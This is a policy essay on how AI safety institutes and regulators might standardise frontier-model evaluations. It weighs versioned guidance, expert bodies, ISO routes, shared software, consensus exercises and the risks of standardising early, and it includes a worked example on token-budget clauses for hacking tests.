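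The simplest design is to number each edition of the guidance and state when the next review is due. An evaluator can then report that a test followed edition 2.1, and readers can look up what that edition required. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends a similar system for the tests. A significant change in design turns version 1.0.0 into 2.0.0, an addition or adjustment turns it into 1.1.0, and a bug fix turns it into 1.0.1. If guidance used the same system, readers who saw the first number change from 1 to 2 would know to be careful when comparing results across editions.

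The Network's document has no version number and sets no date for revision. The members have instead added detail in stages, from the eight points of February 2026 to the longer text of July, and say they may cover the excluded subjects later. NIST, by contrast, numbered its drafts on misuse and explained what had changed in the second. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* promises updates but gives no date.

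Review dates don't help much if the field changes a lot between them. If a group of institutes spends seven months writing a text and replaces it a year after publication, the evidence behind it may be 19 months old by then. More frequent editions would rest on newer evidence, but small institutes would have to rebuild their tests more often, and results from different years would be harder to compare. It would probably work better if the institutes set a fixed date but agreed to start the review early if something specific happened, such as a model solving every task in a recommended test.

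### Laws that refer to the state of the art

Lawmakers can require companies to follow the current state of the art instead of naming a specific test. The EU's code of practice, for example, requires state-of-the-art risk modelling. The duty becomes stricter as methods improve, without lawmakers having to amend the law.

The drawback is that a company may not know what the duty requires until a regulator objects. Suppose a company tested a model's hacking ability in April 2026 with 5 million tokens per attempt. A regulator could point out that UK AISI had published evidence a month earlier that strong models benefit from much larger budgets. The company could answer that one institute's results on private tasks don't define the state of the art. Both positions are reasonable, so someone would have to decide between them.

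Such a duty also achieves little where the best available method is poor. The largest laboratory trial of beginners couldn't rule out that AI models double the success rate, so a company could copy the best existing study and still learn little about its model. The European Commission has had enforcement powers only since August 2026, so it is too early to tell how strictly it will interpret these duties.

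### A standing body of experts

An expert body could decide what counts as the state of the art. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) proposed a group of independent researchers within the EU's institutions that would publish updated evaluation standards about every twelve months, or sooner after an alert. The group would also keep a list of risks, with example experiments that would show each one is present. It would vet outside evaluators, audit tests before and after a model's release, and identify cases where a standard would not improve safety.

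The EU's code of practice later adopted three of the proposal's four criteria for evaluations. It left out portability, which means that different organisations can run the same test on their own equipment without much extra work. Portability matters for international agreement because a government that can't run another country's test has to rely on that country's account of it.

Paskov and colleagues suggest placing the taskforce in either the EU's Scientific Panel or the Advisory Forum. Members of the Panel must be independent of industry, which protects them from pressure but excludes many of the people who know the newest models best. The Forum can include industry experts, and the European standards body CEN has a permanent seat there. CEN cooperates formally with ISO, so its standards could spread beyond Europe. But companies in the Forum could influence the tests they would later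 have to pass.

The proposal acknowledges that the taskforce might fail because it can't match industry salaries, or because conflict-of-interest rules and the need for consensus make it too slow. The taskforce would also need companies to provide versions of their models without safeguards, let outsiders train those models further, and supply information about the training data. Even a well-run taskforce could do harm, because added procedures might discourage new evaluators when there are already too few, and officials might assume a risk is under control because a standard exists for it.

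The EU has put only part of this into practice. AI Evaluation Digest's newsletter *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reported that the Commission had appointed the Scientific Panel. The panel's legal tasks include helping to develop evaluation methods, but not vetting evaluators or auditing companies' tests. The case for the full taskforce rests more on argument than on evidence. The proposal is a working paper that had not completed peer review, and it states as an assumption that the taskforce's benefits would exceed its costs.

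### Institutes as contributors to formal standards

AI safety institutes could also help write formal standards. In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Fort (2024) compares three groups of countries that could work on them. The comparison considers each group's responsiveness, meaning how quickly it can write and revise standards, and its legitimacy, meaning how widely others would accept them.

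| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Standards it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the Seoul declaration | High | Low | High | Measurement, testing and safety thresholds |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Processes, such as responding to incidents |
| The joint AI committee of ISO and IEC | Low | High | Low | Common terms, and ways for systems to work together |

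The ISO and IEC committee had 39 participating and 26 observing members in August 2024, including some outside the Network, such as India and Brazil. Each country has one representative body, usually its national standards organisation, so an institute could only advise that body or supply an expert. The committee typically revises a standard every five years, though it can start sooner. ISO and IEC also sell most of their standards, which disadvantages evaluators with little money.

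Fort suggests combining these routes by having a small group of institutes write a standard quickly and later submit it to ISO and IEC, which would give it wider acceptance. NIST's "zero draft" on AI testing follows a similar plan at the national level, since it is meant to give the formal process a starting text.

The Network has since become something close to Fort's first group. It produced guidance in about seven months, which supports the rating for responsiveness. Fort also expected such a group to be well suited to agreeing on safety thresholds, but the Network's members have published none. Fort's reasoning assumed that these governments were like-minded, and the dispute over British access to American models has weakened that assumption.

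### Shared software and regular joint tests

Evaluators can also build some of what they agree on into software. Inspect, from UK AISI, and Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, are programs that send questions to a model, handle errors and save the logs. Evaluators write each test as separate modules, so another institute can swap the model or the prompt without changing the rest. Both come with many public benchmarks.

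The Network recommends shared programs because evaluators who write everything themselves make more mistakes. In the first joint test, a shared program could have prevented the disagreement that arose because the institutes' software parsed the model's answers differently, but not the disagreement caused by different length limits. A bug in shared software would affect every institute, so at least one should occasionally repeat a test with its own software. Evaluators may also choose a benchmark because it is already installed rather than because it suits their purpose.

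Joint tests can reveal differences that few people writing guidance would have considered, such as whether a program accepts "42 apples" as an answer. The Network's members have run three joint exercises, but the Network has announced no regular timetable for them. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an opinion article on the OECD's AI policy site, also mentions recent tests by South Korea and Singapore of whether agents leak data.

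A timetable would make joint tests more useful. If the institutes included the same open model in every exercise, a change in its score would show that their methods had changed. But joint tests take a lot of staff time, and their results apply directly only to the tasks and models the members chose.

### Consensus exercises among researchers

Researchers can look for agreement without waiting for governments. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) announced Evals-consensus, an initiative that uses the Delphi method. In a Delphi exercise, experts typically answer the same questions separately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and can then revise their own over several rounds. This makes it harder for a famous or talkative participant to dominate. The organisers also fixed their procedure in advance, so they had less room to change it after seeing the answers.

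Evals-consensus published its first guidance by June, after a public consultation. The guidance recommends shared practices for building, documenting, maintaining and using evaluations, and for reporting their results. Individuals and organisations around the world signed a statement supporting it, according to AI Evaluation Digest. The process took only a few months and included people from industry, universities, evaluation companies and government. But the guidance is voluntary, and a list of signatories doesn't show how many evaluators have changed their practices.

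The answers also depend on who takes part and how general the questions are. The Unjournal's *Unjournal evaluation of Towards best practices in AGI safety* reviews a 2023 survey in which experts broadly agreed on what AI companies should do. Both reviewers rated the survey highly but raised concerns about sample bias and about the difference between agreeing with a practice in the abstract and putting it into effect. The second problem could easily arise with evaluations too. If 95% of experts agree that a model should get "an adequate token budget", but half of them mean 2 million tokens and half mean 100 million, they have agreed on very little that affects the score.

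A consensus exercise also depends on the list of practices that organisers put to the experts. *Evaluation Cards* includes a systematic review of at least 52 publications, which sorts their recommendations for use in a later Delphi exercise. Under the reviewers' rules, sorting a practice into a category does not mean endorsing it. This is a sensible precaution, because many papers may repeat a practice that nobody has tested.

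### What guidance can do

The clearest benefit of shared guidance is preventing avoidable mistakes. The Network's document warns that different companies can run the same open model with materially different results, and that answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. An evaluator who has never tested a model may not know this. Such advice is useful to a new institute whichever threat it cares about, and nobody loses an advantage by following it.

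Guidance can also prevent evaluators from choosing their methods after seeing the results. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a step-by-step protocol for planning and reporting evaluations, requires evaluators to register their plans beforehand. The Network's glossary goes further, describing a process in which evaluators write and approve the experiments and a draft report before they start working with the model. Suppose a test can produce an average score, a best-of-ten score and a score without refusals. If evaluators commit to one as the main result, they can't later pick whichever makes the model look safest.

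Shared guidance can also make reports easier to compare. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) is developing methods for comparing biological evaluations across organisations and countries. The group separates what evaluators tested from what their findings can establish. Evaluators may have tested a model by itself, a complete system, its safeguards, or the effect of AI access on what people can do. For example, a Canadian report might say that a model answers 70% of a set of biology questions, while a French report says that a chatbot answers 20%. Both could be right if the Canadians tested the model alone and the French tested a product with filters. Clear labels would show this difference, making readers less likely to think the reports conflict.

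Finally, common guidance sets a minimum standard for new evaluators, which governments can ask them to meet when hiring them. But evaluators may treat the minimum as sufficient. For example, an evaluator who follows every recommendation for a chemistry benchmark may see no need to ask a chemist whether the questions matter.

### What guidance cannot do

A test can be invalid even when evaluators follow good procedure. For example, a written exam may not measure whether a model could help a beginner in a laboratory, even if the evaluators follow every rule. Guidance can require them to explain why the exam is relevant, but someone who knows laboratory work has to judge the explanation.

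Even with shared guidance, evaluators also can't show that a model lacks an ability. If a model fails 60 independent attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be about 5%, because a model with that rate would fail all 60 about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). To rule out a rate above 1% with the same confidence, evaluators would need about 300 failures in a row. Even then, the result would apply only to the prompts, tools and budget they used. Guidance can require more attempts, but it can't specify every better prompt that an attacker might find.

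Common guidance can tell governments to write down a threat model, but it can't prescribe a single one for all of them, since countries face different attackers and have different defences. It also can't settle how much risk is acceptable. The roadmap on the OECD's site, which strongly favours common evaluations, says countries could still differ over whether to make them compulsory.

Deciding how much testing to do also involves a value judgement. According to AI Evaluation Digest, experts from the EU AI Office and elsewhere argued in *Science* that evaluators should check whether a test is suitable and necessary, and then weigh its burden against its effectiveness. Researchers can measure the cost of a test and some of its benefits, but those measurements can't determine how much a government should make a company spend to detect a small additional risk.

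### Whether to standardise early

Supporters of standards make the strongest case against adopting them early. Paskov and colleagues write that without a way to adapt, the mere existence of standards is "insufficient and potentially even harmful". If a law names a test, companies will prepare for that test, and regulators may continue to accept it long after its results have stopped being informative. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI companies, wrote that researchers had little scientific consensus to draw on, which is another reason for caution.

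Research on benchmarks supports this concern. A study of 60 benchmarks, summarised in AI Evaluation Digest, found that half were saturated. Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions were more likely to be saturated, and keeping the questions private gave no reliable protection. A government therefore couldn't keep an official test useful for years just by making it secret. Flaws can also stay hidden for a long time. MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark that developers have used for years, contains about 740 near-duplicate questions, according to the newsletter's June issue. If a law had specified MMLU, officials would have had to amend the law or accept the flaw.

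The most direct case for early standards is in the roadmap on the OECD's site. According to the roadmap, standardising the evaluations behind different countries' rules would lower companies' costs, make it easier to work across borders, and help new companies enter the market. Better evidence could also help governments make decisions faster. The roadmap cites no measurement of these savings, so the benefit is plausible but not demonstrated.

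Enforcement is a stronger reason not to wait. Paskov and colleagues point out that under the EU's law, evaluation results could lead the AI Office to require safeguards, remove a model from the market or, in extreme cases, impose fines. Officials will have trouble defending such decisions if nobody has agreed on what a sound test looks like. A company that chooses its own test can also choose a lenient one. Suppose there are ten reasonable tests, each with an independent 20% chance of making a dangerous model look safe. A company that ran all ten on such a model would have about an 89% chance of finding at least one that did so (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If the company had to name its test beforehand, the chance would be 20%.

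This example supports agreeing early on rules for how companies choose and register tests, but not on a single test. If everyone had to use the same test and it missed the danger, no other result would reveal the mistake. Governments can therefore standardise procedures and reporting now, and keep named tests and numbers in an annex that experts can replace. Fort similarly considers whether the research provides enough evidence when discussing which standards to write. By that criterion, there is enough evidence for rules about logs and held-back questions, but not for a common pass mark for an uplift study.

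### One clause written three ways

A clause on token budgets shows how much the wording matters. Suppose a government requires stronger safeguards for any model that solves at least 40% of a set of hacking tasks. Evaluators test a weaker model one year and a stronger one the next, with these invented results:

| Tokens per attempt | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 18% | 24% |
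| 5 million | 19% | 30% |
| 10 million | 20% | 38% |
| 20 million | 20% | 47% |
| 40 million | 20% | 55% |
| 80 million | 20% | 56% |
| 160 million | 20% | 57% |

The government could write the clause in one of three ways:

- **A fixed number:** "Evaluators shall allow 5 million tokens per attempt."
- **A procedure:** "Evaluators shall start at 2.5 million tokens and keep doubling the budget until two doublings in a row each add less than two percentage points."
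- **A reporting duty:** "Evaluators shall report the success rate at every budget up to the largest they tested, and explain why they stopped there."

The fixed budget works well for the weaker model, which scores 19% and would not exceed 20% with any budget. But the stronger model scores 30% and is not subject to the additional safeguards, although it can solve 57% of the tasks with a larger budget. The government could raise the budget to 160 million, but evaluators would then have to allow the weaker model 16 times as much as it can use. A model stronger than both might need even more.

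Under the procedure, evaluators stop at 10 million tokens for the weaker model and report 20%. Under the same wording, they continue to 160 million tokens for the stronger model and report 57%, which triggers the safeguards.

The reporting duty also remains valid, but it may not produce an answer. If the evaluators stop at 5 million tokens both times, readers can see that the weaker model's curve is nearly flat and the stronger model's is still rising. They would be right to distrust the 30%, but they couldn't tell whether the model's full ability exceeds 40%. The duty still helps outsiders. ISED says a report must provide enough information to judge how broadly the results apply, and the duty gives them part of that information.

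| Wording | Weaker model | Stronger model | Does the clause survive the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | 19%, no safeguards required | 30%, no safeguards required | No |
| Procedure | 20%, no safeguards required | 57%, safeguards required | Yes |
| Reporting duty, if testing stops at 5 million | 19%, with a nearly flat curve | 30%, with a rising curve | Yes, but the decision stays open |

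The procedure may stop testing too early by chance. With 100 attempts, one additional success looks like a gain of one percentage point, but the true gain could be about five. A model may also gain nothing between 5 and 20 million tokens and then solve its first long tasks at 80 million. Evaluators could reduce this risk by trying the hardest tasks once at a much larger budget. A model that keeps improving would require ever larger budgets, and the cost would eventually force a small institute to stop.

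The procedure and the reporting duty therefore work best together. Evaluators would double the budget until the gains became small or they reached a spending limit, then publish the whole curve of score against budget and the reason they stopped. The spending limit would be a fixed number, but officials could put it in a dated annex and update it every few months. If evaluators reached the limit while the score was still rising, the government would treat a result below 40% as inconclusive, not as a pass.

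The Network's July 2026 guidance comes closest to the reporting duty. It recommends that evaluators set a model's reasoning effort to suit their objective and report the setting, but it doesn't specify when to stop increasing it. The guidance does not cover agents, though it notes that larger token budgets matter more for them. The members could include a procedure for increasing budgets in their planned guidance on agents.
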